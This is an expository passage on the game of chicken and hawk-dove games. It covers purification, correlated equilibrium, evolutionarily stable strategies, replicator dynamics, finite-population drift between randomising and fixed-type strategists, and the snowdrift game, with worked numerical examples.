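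John Harsanyi replied in 1973 that the payoffs in a table are never quite complete. People have small private reasons for preferring one action, which vary from day to day and can't be observed by others. Suppose each driver gets an extra payoff x from driving on, equally likely to be anywhere between −a and a. It may be negative if the driver is feeling cautious. Anna and Ben each know their own x but not the other's, and the two values are independent.

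If Ben drives on with probability h, Anna's advantage from driving on is 6 − 9h + x. She should drive on when x is above 9h − 6 and swerve when it is below. The probability that x is above this cut-off is

(a − (9h − 6))/(2a).

In an equilibrium where both drivers use the same cut-off, this probability must itself equal h. Solving for h gives

h = (a + 6)/(2a + 9).

With a = 1, each driver drives on when x is above −3/11, which happens with probability 7/11, or about 0.636. With a = 0.1 the probability is about 0.663, and it approaches 2/3 as a shrinks towards zero. Each driver strictly prefers the chosen action except exactly at the cut-off, so neither tosses a coin, but the choice looks random to the other driver. Harsanyi proved that the mixed equilibria of almost all games can arise in this way, a result known as the purification theorem.

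This answers the objection but gives the drivers no reason to prefer the mixed equilibrium. As long as a is below 3, there are also equilibria in which one driver always drives on and the other always swerves, whatever their private reasons. The calculation above also assumes that those reasons are independent. If fog makes both drivers cautious, Anna can learn something about Ben's likely choice from her own mood, and the calculation no longer holds.

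Aumann drops deliberate randomising. In his account, each player makes a definite choice, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about it. He also allows the players' private information to be correlated, so they can reach outcomes that independent mixing can't produce.

### Recommendations from a third party

The simplest way to link the drivers' choices is a coin that both can see. If they agree that Anna drives on after heads and Ben after tails, neither gains by breaking the agreement, and each has an expected payoff of 9 instead of 5. Private recommendations can sometimes give higher payoffs than a public coin. Aumann uses the chicken game with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0, where each driver's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium is 14/3. A device picks (H, D), (D, H) or (D, D), each with probability 1/3, and shows each driver only their own move.

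If Anna's recommendation is hawk, she knows that Ben's is dove. She gets 7 if she obeys and 6 if she disobeys. If her recommendation is dove, Ben's is equally likely to be hawk or dove. She then gets an average of (2 + 6)/2 = 4 if she obeys and (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5 if she disobeys. She should obey in both cases, and so should Ben. When both obey, each gets an average of (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

Aumann calls such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by departing from a recommendation while the others follow theirs. Together the drivers average 10, compared with 9 at a pure equilibrium and 28/3 at the mixed one, so no lottery over those three equilibria could match it. The recommendations must stay private, because if both drivers could see that the device had picked (D, D), each would drive on to get 7 instead of 6.

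Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, discuss an earlier example of Aumann's, from 1974, that has the same device and the same four payoffs but adds a third action. That action earns 3 against a hawk, where dove earns 2, so neither of chicken's pure equilibria is still an equilibrium. With the device, each player still gets 5, more than at any of the game's Nash equilibria. Forges and Ray report that in laboratory experiments with a mediator, a vast majority of subjects follow the recommendations, though their reasons are hard to disentangle.

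Aumann also proved that players' choices form a correlated equilibrium even without a device, if the players start from the same beliefs and each maximises expected payoff given what they know. This gives a reason to expect a correlated equilibrium, but it doesn't help Anna and Ben choose one, because all three of their original equilibria are correlated equilibria, and so is every lottery over them.

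With the payoffs of 15, 9, 3 and 0, the same device fails. A driver told to play hawk should still obey, for 15 instead of 9. But a driver told to play dove expects (3 + 9)/2 = 6 from obeying and (0 + 15)/2 = 7.5 from driving on. The chance of meeting a hawk is only 1/2, and swerving isn't worthwhile until that chance reaches h* = 2/3. The drivers would obey if the device picked (D, D) no more than one time in five and divided the rest equally between the pure equilibria. But they would gain nothing over the coin, because two doves get 18 between them, the same as a hawk and a dove, so each driver would still expect 9.

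## Animals fighting over a resource: why random mixing leaves one equilibrium

Anna and Ben's game has three equilibria, and they could not tell from the payoffs or by reasoning which one to expect. A large population whose members meet at random settles on the mixed equilibrium from any starting mix that includes both actions. Biologists found this result while trying to explain why animals so rarely fight to the death.

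### Why animals hold back

In many species, males compete for mates or territory without seriously injuring each other. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) gives several examples. Male snakes often wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash their antlers together furiously, but don't attack a rival that turns away and exposes its side. The Arabian oryx has such long, backward-pointing horns that two males must kneel to fight with them.

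The accepted explanation for restraint in fights was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price objected that natural selection acts mainly on individuals. A male that fought without restraint would take mates from restrained rivals and pass the habit on to his offspring, even if the species suffered. They thought that selection between groups could outweigh this advantage only in special circumstances, so they looked for a reason restraint might benefit the individual.

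They simulated contests on a computer between equally strong animals that take turns to move. At each turn an animal can use a conventional tactic such as wrestling, use a dangerous one such as biting, or retreat. A dangerous move has a one in ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then retreats. The winner scores 60, a serious injury costs 100 and a scratch costs 2. Animals that avoid serious injury also score up to 20 for a short contest. There were five strategies:

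- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics, and retreats at once if the opponent does.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics, until it wins or suffers a serious injury.
- Bully attacks dangerously, but backs down if the opponent keeps fighting back.
- Retaliator fights conventionally, but answers danger with danger.
- Prober-Retaliator does the same, but occasionally tries a dangerous move and continues if the opponent doesn't hit back.

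The table shows what each strategy on the left earned on average against three of the five opponents, over 2,000 contests per pairing.

| | Against Mouse | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mouse** | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| **Hawk** | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| **Bully** | 80.0 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| **Retaliator** | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 |

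If nearly every animal is a Hawk, nearly every opponent is one too. Against a Hawk, another Hawk earns −19.5, while a Mouse earns 19.5 and a Bully 4.9, so the number of Hawks should fall. A population of Mice isn't stable either, because a Hawk among Mice earns 80 and a Mouse only 29. Among Retaliators, a Retaliator and a Mouse each earn 29, and no other strategy earns more. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was stable and Hawk was not.

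Moderate changes to the numbers don't alter this, but large ones do. If a dangerous move causes serious injury nine times in ten, animals do better by striking first, and Hawk becomes stable. Hawk is also the best strategy if retreating is as bad as a serious injury, as it would be for an animal that fights only one battle in its life and can't breed unless it wins.

### From five strategies to two

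The Mouse and Hawk entries in the table form a hawk-dove game with T = 80, R = 29, S = 19.5 and P = −19.5. These payoffs follow the chicken ordering and give G = 51, L = 39 and h* = 51/90, or about 0.57. Maynard Smith and Price didn't analyse this smaller game. Their article also doesn't contain the two-strategy version based on the value V of a resource and the cost C of an injury, although later authors often credit them with it. Maynard Smith's 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games* made that version the standard example, and by then Mouse had been renamed Dove.

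In the standard version, a hawk takes the resource from a dove. Two doves share it, or decide without fighting which of them gets it, so each gets V/2 on average. Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win V or to lose C.

| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk earns** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove earns** | 0 | V/2 |

From the table, G = V/2, L = (C − V)/2 and G + L = C/2. If V is less than C, both G and L are positive and

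h* = G/(G + L) = V/C.

If V is greater than C, L is negative and hawk is the dominant action. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone plays hawk and gets an average of (V − C)/2, although they would each get V/2 if everyone played dove. The traders' pitch was worth 12 and losing a fight cost 18, so V/C is 2/3, as before. The 3 from regular customers doesn't affect the result.

When the players are animals, payoffs are contributions to reproductive success. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, points out that V is then the difference in reproductive success between winning and losing. If two birds contest a territory, V is how many more young a bird can expect to raise there than in the habitat the loser has to use. He argued that game theory is therefore easier to apply to animals than to people, because food, injury and death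 all affect the number of offspring, whereas human satisfactions have no common scale. Křivan and Cressman (2022), in *The asymmetric Hawk-Dove game with costs measured as time lost*, doubt that this common scale helps much in practice. A stag may win several females or suffer a serious injury, and they see no way to measure both in the same units. Although the scale exists in principle, a biologist can't calculate V/C without measuring V and C on it.

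### A straight line that falls

Animals don't need to calculate anything for the theory to apply to them, because natural selection replaces reason (Maynard Smith, 1989, *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*). The main result holds for every anti-coordination game, whether or not V and C describe its payoffs.

Let h be the share of hawks in a large population. Under random mixing, every member meets a hawk with probability h, whatever that member plays. Hawk's advantage over dove is therefore

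(1 − h)G − hL = G − (G + L)h.

This is a straight line that starts at G when there are no hawks, falls to −L when there are only hawks, and crosses zero once, at h*. Hawks therefore do better than doves when hawks are rare and worse when hawks are common. In the traders' game the advantage is 6 − 9h, so hawks earn 5.1 more than doves when one trader in ten is a hawk, and 2.1 less when nine in ten are.

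Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, turned this comparison into an equation for change over time. They assumed that parents pass their strategy on to their offspring, or that individuals switch to strategies that are doing well. In the simplest case, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund later named this rule the replicator equation.

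With two actions, hawk's payoff exceeds the average by 1 − h times its advantage over dove. The replicator equation is therefore

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(G − (G + L)h) = (G + L)h(1 − h)(h* − h).

For the traders this is 9h(1 − h)(2/3 − h). In *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*, Kohli and Haslam (2017) obtain (C/2)h(1 − h)(V/C − h) for the V and C version. This agrees because G + L = C/2.

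The hawk share stays constant at 0, h* and 1. It does so at 0 and 1 only because one of the actions is missing, so nobody can inherit or copy it. A few hawks among doves increase at a rate close to G, and a few doves among hawks at a rate close to L. Near h*, the gap between the hawk share and h* shrinks at a rate of about GL/(G + L), which is 2 for the traders.

From any starting mix of hawks and doves, the hawk share approaches h* under any equation in which the share changes continuously, at a rate that depends continuously on h, and the better-paid action spreads whenever both are present. If the share starts between 0 and h*, it rises because hawks earn more than doves there. It can't pass h*, because above h* hawks earn less than doves and their share falls. A share that keeps rising without passing h* must approach a limit. That limit can't be below h*, because hawks would still be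 spreading there at a positive rate and would carry the share past it, so the limit is h*. The same argument shows that a share starting between h* and 1 falls toward h*.

This proof covers inheritance, imitation and gradual learning. It works because the hawk share is a single number, which can only go up or down. With three strategies, the mix in the population can cycle. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, show that this happens in some versions of rock-paper-scissors, even though the game has an equilibrium with all three strategies present.

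### A strategy that no mutant can invade

We can also ask whether a population is stable without specifying how behaviour changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* calls this the static approach. Maynard Smith and Price used this approach when they defined an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Roughly, a strategy is an ESS if, when most members of a population adopt it, no mutant strategy would do better.

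For the exact definition, let W(p, q) be the expected payoff to someone who plays hawk with probability p when opponents play hawk with probability q. The strategy p is an ESS if, for every other strategy q, one of these conditions holds:

- W(p, p) > W(q, p)
- W(p, p) = W(q, p) and W(p, q) > W(q, q)

Rare mutants nearly always meet ordinary members of the population, so their success depends first on how well they do against those opponents. If they do only as well as ordinary members do, the outcome depends on the occasional meetings with mutants, and the ordinary strategy is stable only if it does better against mutants than they do against each other.

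By this definition, Retaliator is not quite an ESS. Mice and Retaliators each score 29 whether they meet their own type or the other, so Mice can increase by chance. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that if more than 7 per cent of the animals are Mice, Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the most common type.

In an anti-coordination game, every strategy earns the same against a population that plays h*, so the second condition has to decide. Playing hawk with probability p earns dove's payoff plus p times hawk's advantage. The difference between playing h* and playing q, against a population that plays q, is therefore

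W(h*, q) − W(q, q) = (h* − q)(G − (G + L)q) = (G + L)(h* − q)².

A square can't be negative, so this is positive for every q other than h*, which makes h* an ESS. A trader who plays hawk with probability 2/3 makes 13 in a market where everyone else plays dove, while the others make 9. If everyone else plays hawk, the trader makes 1 and the others make 0.

There is no other ESS. If everyone plays hawk with a probability below h*, a mutant that always plays hawk earns more, and if the probability is above h*, a mutant that always plays dove earns more. John Haigh proved in an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 article that every symmetric game with two strategies has an ESS, except in trivial cases where a player's own choice makes no difference. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026) show in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* that a game has a mixed ESS exactly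 when, in the letters used here, T > R and S > P, so only anti-coordination games have one.

The squared expression also shows how strongly selection acts against mutants. Mutants that make up a share e of the population earn e(G + L)(h* − q)² less than everyone else, so they are at a disadvantage whatever their share, but a very small one while they are rare. If 1 per cent of traders always play hawk and the rest play h*, the hawks make only 0.01 less per encounter. Rare mutants may therefore survive for a long time by luck.

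*State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) requires a strategy to remain a best reply when the population's behaviour changes slightly, and the mixed equilibrium fails this stricter test. If the hawk share is just above V/C, dove earns more than the mixture, so the mixture is no longer a best reply. As the paper notes, this doesn't contradict the ESS result. When there are too many hawks, doves spread because dove is the better reply, and that brings the hawk share back to V/C.

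Neither the replicator equation nor the squared expression depends on whether every animal randomises or some always play hawk and the others always play dove. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) examines this distinction.

### Where the pure equilibria went

In the best-reply diagram for two players, with one player's probability of hawk on each axis, the pure equilibria were at the top left and bottom right corners. In a single population without roles, both players come from the same group, so each is a hawk with the same probability h. The population's possible states therefore form the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The mixed equilibrium lies on this diagonal, but neither pure equilibrium does. For this reason, Hofbauer and Sigmund count only pairs in which both players use the same strategy when they study a symmetric game in one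 population.

At the traders' equilibrium, hawks meet doves in 4/9 of encounters, and neither player in such an encounter could have gained by choosing differently. But under random mixing, not every encounter can be like this, because the probability that an encounter pairs a hawk with a dove is 2h(1 − h), which is never more than one half. To exceed that, players would need some way to tell who should play which part, such as a rule that the first to arrive plays hawk. Kohli and Haslam find that such rules are stable when animals can act on who owns a territory.

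Random mixing also removes two objections to the mixed equilibrium. Nothing distinguishes one side of an encounter from the other, so it is no longer hard to see why both should behave alike, as it was when two people could recognise each other. Nor does it matter that Anna had no clear reason to choose the odds that kept Ben indifferent. In a population, hawks spread when their share is below the equilibrium level and decline when it is above, without anyone needing a reason to choose those odds.

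Random mixing does not favour mixed equilibria in every game. In coordination games, G and L are both negative, so hawk's advantage, G − (G + L)h, rises with h. It still crosses zero at G/(G + L), but a population that moves slightly away from that point then moves further away. Suppose two people meeting on a path each score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. If we call keeping left hawk, then G = L = −1 and hawk's advantage is 2h − 1. When 51 per cent of people keep left, keeping left scores more, so it spreads until everyone does it. In both pure equilibria the players choose the same side, so these equilibria lie on the diagonal and a single population can reach either.

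### What the equilibrium costs

Every contest in the V and C game leaves one animal with the resource or two with half each, so payoffs would average V/2 if there were no injuries. Two hawks meet with probability h², and one of them then loses C. The average payoff is therefore

V/2 − h²C/2.

For the traders, who also earn 3 from regular customers, the average payoff is 9 − 9h². It is 9 if nobody plays hawk, 5 at equilibrium and 0 if everybody does. An all-dove population has the highest average, but it isn't stable because the first hawk makes 15. When 10 per cent of traders are hawks, a hawk makes 13.5 and a dove 8.4, while the average has dropped only from 9 to 8.91. Hawks keep spreading because they earn more than doves, even though their spread lowers the average.

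At equilibrium each animal gets V²/(2C) less than it would in a population of doves, a loss of 4 for the traders. As fights become more damaging, they become rarer and the loss shrinks. When C is much larger than V, nearly every contest ends without a fight. Chen and colleagues see this as an explanation of restrained fighting. It doesn't require animals to act for the good of the species.

The two-strategy game leaves out a lot about real species. The strategy that did best in the original simulations was to hit back, an option neither hawks nor doves have, so V/C shouldn't be taken as a forecast of how often deer or snakes will escalate a fight. The broader prediction, that animals will sometimes do one thing and sometimes another, had some early support. Maynard Smith recalled in 1989 that after his article with Price appeared, he learned that Geoff Parker had already found dung flies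 behaving this way.

The model also assumes that each of two doves expects V/2. In his 1974 article, Maynard Smith considered contests without physical contact, where the animal that displays for longer wins and both lose more the longer the contest lasts. He found an ESS in which the loss an animal will accept before giving up varies at random, with an exponential distribution whose average is V. On average each animal loses V/2, which cancels out its expected gain. He thought that observations of Siamese fighting fish agreed rather well with this, since their contests vary widely in length.

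If the traders who now share a pitch instead decided who got it by waiting like this, R would fall from 9 to 3. G would then be 12, and h* would rise to 4/5. Each trader would average only 3, no more than regular customers bring in. There would still be only one stable equilibrium, because G and L are both positive.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that hawks and doves are equally likely to meet a hawk, which isn't true if animals tend to meet relatives or neighbours. It also assumes that no animal can recognise a hawk before choosing what to do. Maynard Smith and Price noticed that the best reply to a Hawk in their table is to retreat at once, so an animal could gain by being visibly reckless, provided that others couldn't fake the sign. They suggested male elephants in musth as a possible example. Musth is a periodic state of aggression in which a dark fluid runs down the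 face and other elephants keep away. Anna gained similarly by locking her steering while Ben watched.

Gradual change also matters. Suppose all the traders compared their takings every evening and switched to whichever action had paid more that day. A market with few hawks would have only hawks the next day and only doves the day after, and it would keep alternating between the two.

Smaller jumps can have a similar effect. If the hawk share changes each day by d times the replicator equation's rate, then near the traders' equilibrium of 2/3, its gap from equilibrium is multiplied by about 1 − 2d each day. When d is below 1/2, the share approaches 2/3 from one side. When d is between 1/2 and 1, it overshoots but still gets closer, and when d is above 1, it moves away. With d = 1.2, a market that starts with 60 per cent hawks ends up alternating between about 57 and 82 per cent.

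Taylor and Jonker showed that an ESS can be unstable when generations don't overlap, but their example has three strategies. In their model, each generation multiplies the number of animals using a strategy by one plus that strategy's payoff. With only two strategies, a larger share of hawks in one generation always leads to a larger share in the next. A population that starts below h* therefore stays below it and moves closer to it each generation.

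Hawk's advantage over dove changes linearly with the share of hawks only if all contests take the same time. Křivan and Cressman studied a game in which hawks that fight lose time instead of risking injury. In one of their examples, the resource is worth 2, every contest lasts one unit of time, and a hawk that loses to another hawk has to rest for ten units. Because there is no injury, the standard game would have C = 0 and hawk would dominate. When the resting time is counted, hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks is about 0.48 or 0.92. A population that starts below 0.92 settles at 0.48, and one that starts above 0.92 ends up with only hawks.

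The payoff lines bend because resting hawks aren't available to fight, so the chance of meeting a hawk no longer equals the share of hawks in the population. A population of hawks is stable because a dove among them never wins anything, while a hawk sometimes wins between rests. If a contest between a hawk and a dove lasts more than twice as long as one between two doves, hawks can't invade a population of doves. Only the proof's test for stability still applies: a mixed state is stable if hawks do better than doves when the share of hawks is slightly lower, and worse when it is slightly higher.

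The V and C game also combines births and deaths in a single payoff. Argasinski, Bedi and Broom (2026) separate them in *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*. In their model, the winner of a contest produces F offspring, and the loser of a fight between hawks dies with probability D. Each newborn tries one nest site at random and survives only if the site is free. If a fraction f of sites are free, a winner has fF surviving offspring on average, and hawks spread when their share of the population is below fF/D. This threshold is V/C with V = fF and C = D, so V now depends on how crowded the population is.

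Suppose first that animals breed only by winning contests and die only in fights. When the population size is steady, average births of fF/2 equal average deaths of h²D/2, so fF/D equals h². Hawks would spread only if h were below h², which is impossible when h is between 0 and 1, so the mixed equilibrium disappears.

Deaths from other causes free more nest sites and can bring it back, though not alone. If b is the rate of such deaths, hawks and doves do equally well when

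h = h² + 2b/D.

With D = 1 and b = 0.065, this gives hawk shares of about 0.15 and 0.85, and only the smaller is stable. If b is greater than D/8, there is no solution. In the replicator equation, a hard winter that killed hawks and doves at the same rate would not change h. In this model, it frees nest sites and makes winning more valuable. In simulations by Argasinski and colleagues, the hawk share rises and falls with seasonal deaths.

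*Instant cost and delayed reward* (Argasinski, Rudnicki and Szczelina, 2026) explains that the single payoff is still accurate if crowding kills adult hawks and doves at the same rate. The paper also includes the time that young animals need to mature. The mix of newborns joining the population then depends on an earlier share of hawks, while the mix of deaths depends on the present one. With this kind of crowding, the share of hawks can overshoot its equilibrium and oscillate, but it eventually settles.

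The equilibrium can become unstable if crowding reduces the number of young that animals produce. In one example, this happens when the time the young take to mature exceeds about 2.5 times the average interval between an animal's contests. When they take about 39 times that interval, the population's size and its share of hawks vary chaotically.

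## Individuals who randomise, or a mixture of fixed types

Two thirds of the moves in the traders' market could be hawk because every trader plays hawk two times in three, or because two thirds of the traders always play hawk while the rest always play dove. Biologists call a population monomorphic if all its members follow the same strategy, and polymorphic if it contains different types. A visitor couldn't tell which kind of market this was just by counting moves, and would have to follow individual traders from one encounter to the next, as experimenters can with human players.

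### A line of resting points

Under random mixing, payoffs depend on the overall share of hawk moves, h, and not on who makes them. At h*, every strategy earns the same payoff, so selection favours none of them.

Suppose a population contains pure hawks, pure doves, and randomisers who play hawk with probability h*. The randomisers average h*, so the whole population does too if the fixed types also average h*. This requires pure hawks and pure doves in the ratio G to L, which is two to one for the traders. The share of randomisers can be anything. A market of 90 traders can rest with 60 pure hawks and 30 pure doves, with 40 pure hawks, 20 pure doves and 30 randomisers, or with 90 randomisers. If we draw all possible compositions as a triangle with one type at each corner, the resting points form a straight line from the all-randomiser corner to the point on the opposite side where pure hawks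 and pure doves are in the ratio G to L.

Boccabella, Natalini and Pareschi (2010), in *On a continuous mixed strategies model for evolutionary game theory*, allow individuals to play hawk with any probability at all. Every distribution of strategies with the right average is then a resting point. Where a population ends up therefore depends on where it started. Karev (2018), in *Evolutionary games*, shows that the hawk share obeys

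dh/dt = v(G − (G + L)h),

where v is the variance of the individuals' probabilities of playing hawk. If there are only fixed types, v is h(1 − h), and this is the ordinary replicator equation. The more randomisers there are, the more slowly the hawk share returns to h* after a disturbance. With nine randomisers to every fixed type, the traders' market returns at a tenth of the speed. If everyone uses the same probability, v is zero and nothing changes, even when that probability is wrong, until someone with a different strategy arrives.

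Karev calls the process in hawk-dove games "selection of everybody", because it stops before any strategy has disappeared. Suppose the traders' probabilities of playing hawk are at first spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the average is 1/2. Aggressive traders do better until the average reaches 2/3, when traders who always play hawk are about 8.6 times as common as those who never do. In a prisoner's dilemma, selection would continue until almost everyone played hawk.

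### Why chance might favour randomisers

Real populations are finite, so chance births and deaths keep pushing them off the line. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) report in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* that Maynard Smith argued in 1988 that finite hawk-dove populations are more likely to consist of randomisers than of fixed types.

Suppose nearly all the traders are fixed types, and chance raises the share of hawks from 2/3 to 0.7. Hawks then earn 4.5 and doves 4.8, for an average of 4.59, while a randomiser earns 4.6. If chance lowers the share by the same amount, hawks earn 5.5 and doves 5.2, for an average of 5.39, and a randomiser earns 5.4. Randomisers never do as well as the type that has become too rare, but they beat the average whichever way the share of hawks moves. Their advantage is (G + L)(h* − h)², the squared expression used to show that h* is an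 ESS.

In *The Effect of a Random Drift on Mixed and Pure Strategies*, Martins and Vicente (2007) concluded that even the slightest noise leads to the extinction of the fixed types. In their simulation, a single randomiser's descendants eventually replaced everyone else. But the noise in their equation disturbs only the balance between the two fixed types. In a finite population, chance also changes the number of randomisers, and a small group of them may die out.

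Finite population size can also put randomisers at a direct disadvantage, because nobody meets themselves. In the market with 40 pure hawks, 20 pure doves and 30 randomisers, a hawk has one fewer hawk to meet than a dove has. On average, a hawk earns about 5.06, a dove about 4.96 and a randomiser exactly 5. The fixed types together average 5.02, slightly more than the randomisers. This difference and the average benefit that randomisers get from fluctuations are both inversely proportional to population size, so neither becomes negligible relative to the other in a large population.

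Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, analysed a series of models, ending with a finite hawk-dove population, and found only subtle differences in how selection acts on randomising individuals and on a mixture of fixed types. Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, showed that finite population size has effects of the same order of magnitude for and against an all-randomising population. In their simulations, such a population evolved much less often than earlier work had reported, and how often depended on population size, the kind of competition, and the starting strategies.

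### Fast return, slow drift

*Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, July 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. It adds the noise of random births and deaths to the replicator equation for a population of size K, then separates fast changes from slow ones. Selection quickly returns the population to the line whenever chance moves it away. Selection does not push the population along the line, so the population wanders until it reaches an end, where either everyone randomises or only the two fixed types remain. This takes time proportional to K.

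The wandering slightly favours the randomisers, because they gain a small advantage whenever the population leaves the line. Chance typically moves the hawk share away from h* by an amount proportional to 1/√K, and the randomisers' advantage depends on the square of that distance, so it is proportional to 1/K. Chance also takes a time proportional to K to change the number of randomisers by a large amount. The two effects therefore keep the same relative strength however large the population is, whereas selection usually outweighs chance in large populations.

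For C = 2V, where h* is 1/2, Nunn and his co-authors obtain a simple expression for that relative strength. Let z be the combined share of the two fixed types. Twice the average push on z, divided by the variance of its random movement, is 1 − 1/z. This is negative whenever any randomisers are present, so the push is always towards more of them. The standard formula for a random process with two end points then gives the chance that randomisers take over:

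((1 + z)e^(−z) − 2/e)/(1 − 2/e).

The formula doesn't include the population size. If the population starts with equal thirds of pure hawks, pure doves and randomisers, z is 2/3 and the chance is about 0.45. By luck alone the randomisers would have a chance of 1/3, so they have an advantage, but they still lose slightly more often than they win. Two simulations that start from the same mixture can easily end differently, and a larger population doesn't make this less likely.

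| Randomisers at the start | Chance that they take over |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| One third | 45 per cent |
| One half | 66 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 99.98 per cent |

In the table, rare randomisers take over far more often than rare fixed types. Randomisers that start at 1 per cent of the population take over about once in 70 attempts, a little more often than they would by chance alone. Fixed types that start at 1 per cent take over only about once in 5,300. They can displace the randomisers only if pure hawks and pure doves increase roughly in step, because a type that gets ahead of the other becomes too common and earns less than the randomisers. When the fixed types' share z is small, their chance of taking over is about 1.9z², so halving z divides that chance by four. The chance for rare randomisers is proportional to their share.

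### What mutation changes

A new randomiser in a population of fixed types has a modest chance of taking over, whereas fixed types that appear among randomisers nearly always die out. If mutation could produce only these three strategies, the population would therefore consist of randomisers most of the time.

Mutants may also play hawk with some other probability. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers consider mutations that are rare enough for the population to settle between them, but not so rare that one of two coexisting types dies out by chance before the next mutation. At most three strategies are then likely to be present at once. Two strategies on the same side of h* compete until one disappears, which takes time proportional to K. If one strategy plays hawk with probability above h* and the other below, each does better when it becomes rare, and the time until either disappears grows exponentially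 with K.

The outcome over many mutations depends on which strategies are already present. If all of them play hawk less often than h*, selection favours mutants closer to h*, and does so more reliably in larger populations. The typical distance from h* is proportional to 1/√K, so quadrupling the population halves it. The population ends up consisting of nearly identical randomisers.

But if there is also a group of pure hawks, mutants closer to h* still have an advantage among the less aggressive strategies, but it no longer grows relative to chance as the population gets larger. The less aggressive type can therefore drift well away from h*, while the number of hawks adjusts to keep the overall average in place. The population can stay divided into distinct types for a very long time, even though no type earns more than another at equilibrium. So the advantage Maynard Smith identified for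 randomisers is real, but it does not guarantee a population of them.

### How long both actions survive

If everyone randomises, both actions survive as long as the population does. In a finite population of fixed types, one type can disappear by chance and can't return without mutation, so without mutation one type must eventually be lost.

Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, calculate how long it takes one type to take over a population of constant size N. At each step, one individual reproduces, chosen with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member. If the two types always had equal payoffs, a single mutant whose descendants took over would need N(N − 1) steps on average. For 100 individuals, that is 9,900 steps, or 99 births per individual. When each type does better while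 rare, as in a hawk-dove game, the time grows exponentially with N. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) reports the same exponential growth in simulations of a single hawk-dove population.

For the traders' payoffs, Antal and Scheuring's formulas imply that the expected wait before a type is lost by chance grows roughly as e^(0.217N), so every ten additional traders make it about nine times as long. As the population grows, such a loss soon becomes too slow to matter in practice. Drift along the line is far faster, since it takes a time proportional to the population size.

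This depends on how strongly payoffs affect reproduction. Suppose every trader also earned 100 from regular customers. The equilibria and the replicator equation would not change, but a hawk's chance of reproducing depends on the ratio of its payoff to a dove's, which would now always be close to one. The wait would grow only as about e^(0.005N), so ten more traders would lengthen it by about 5 per cent.

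More generally, let an individual's chance of reproducing be proportional to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w measures the strength of selection. If w is small but the population is large enough for selection to matter, the expected wait grows roughly as

e^(wN(G + L)k²/2),

where k is the smaller of h* and 1 − h*. Doubling the strength of selection has the same effect on the exponent as doubling the population. Both types last longest when h* is near 1/2, because chance then has to carry the population a long way in either direction. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, calculate the waiting time for stronger selection as well. They show that the usual approximation, which treats births and deaths as smooth random noise, is less accurate there than their own method, which they designed for rare, large fluctuations.

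Mutation can bring back a type that has disappeared. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, simulated a snowdrift game with 200 players, in which one newborn in a hundred was a mutant. The population spent most of its time near a mixture of both actions and fluctuated more widely when selection was weaker. They found that populations lost an action only when selection was weak and mutation was rare.

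## Drivers in a snowdrift: when partners are neighbours or kin

The hawk-dove game also describes situations in which nobody fights. Suppose snow has blocked a road and stopped two drivers, one on each side. Getting home is worth b to each of them, and clearing the road costs c in effort. A driver can get out and shovel, which is dove, or stay in the warm car and leave the work to the other, which is hawk. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, credit the story to Robert Sugden, who told it in 1986. The payoffs are:

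- T = b for staying in the car while the other driver shovels
- R = b − c/2 for sharing the work
- S = b − c for shovelling alone
- P = 0 if both stay in their cars.

If b is greater than c, these payoffs follow the chicken ordering. G is c/2 and L is b − c, so the general formula for the mixed equilibrium gives

h* = G/(G + L) = c/(2b − c),

where h* is now the share of drivers who stay in their cars.

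If b is 15 and c is 12, the payoffs are 15, 9, 3 and 0, as in the traders' game, and h* is again 2/3. In 4/9 of encounters both drivers stay put and neither gets home, although clearing the road would benefit them by 30 in total and take only 12 in effort. If c were 3, h* would be 1/9, and both would stay put in only 1/81 of encounters.

*Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004) explains the match with the traders' game. It shows that the game with a resource worth V and an injury costing C is equivalent to a snowdrift game with c = V and b = (V + C)/2, because the payoffs differ only by a constant. The cost of shovelling therefore corresponds to the value of the resource, so raising it makes hawks more common, whereas raising the cost of injury makes them rarer.

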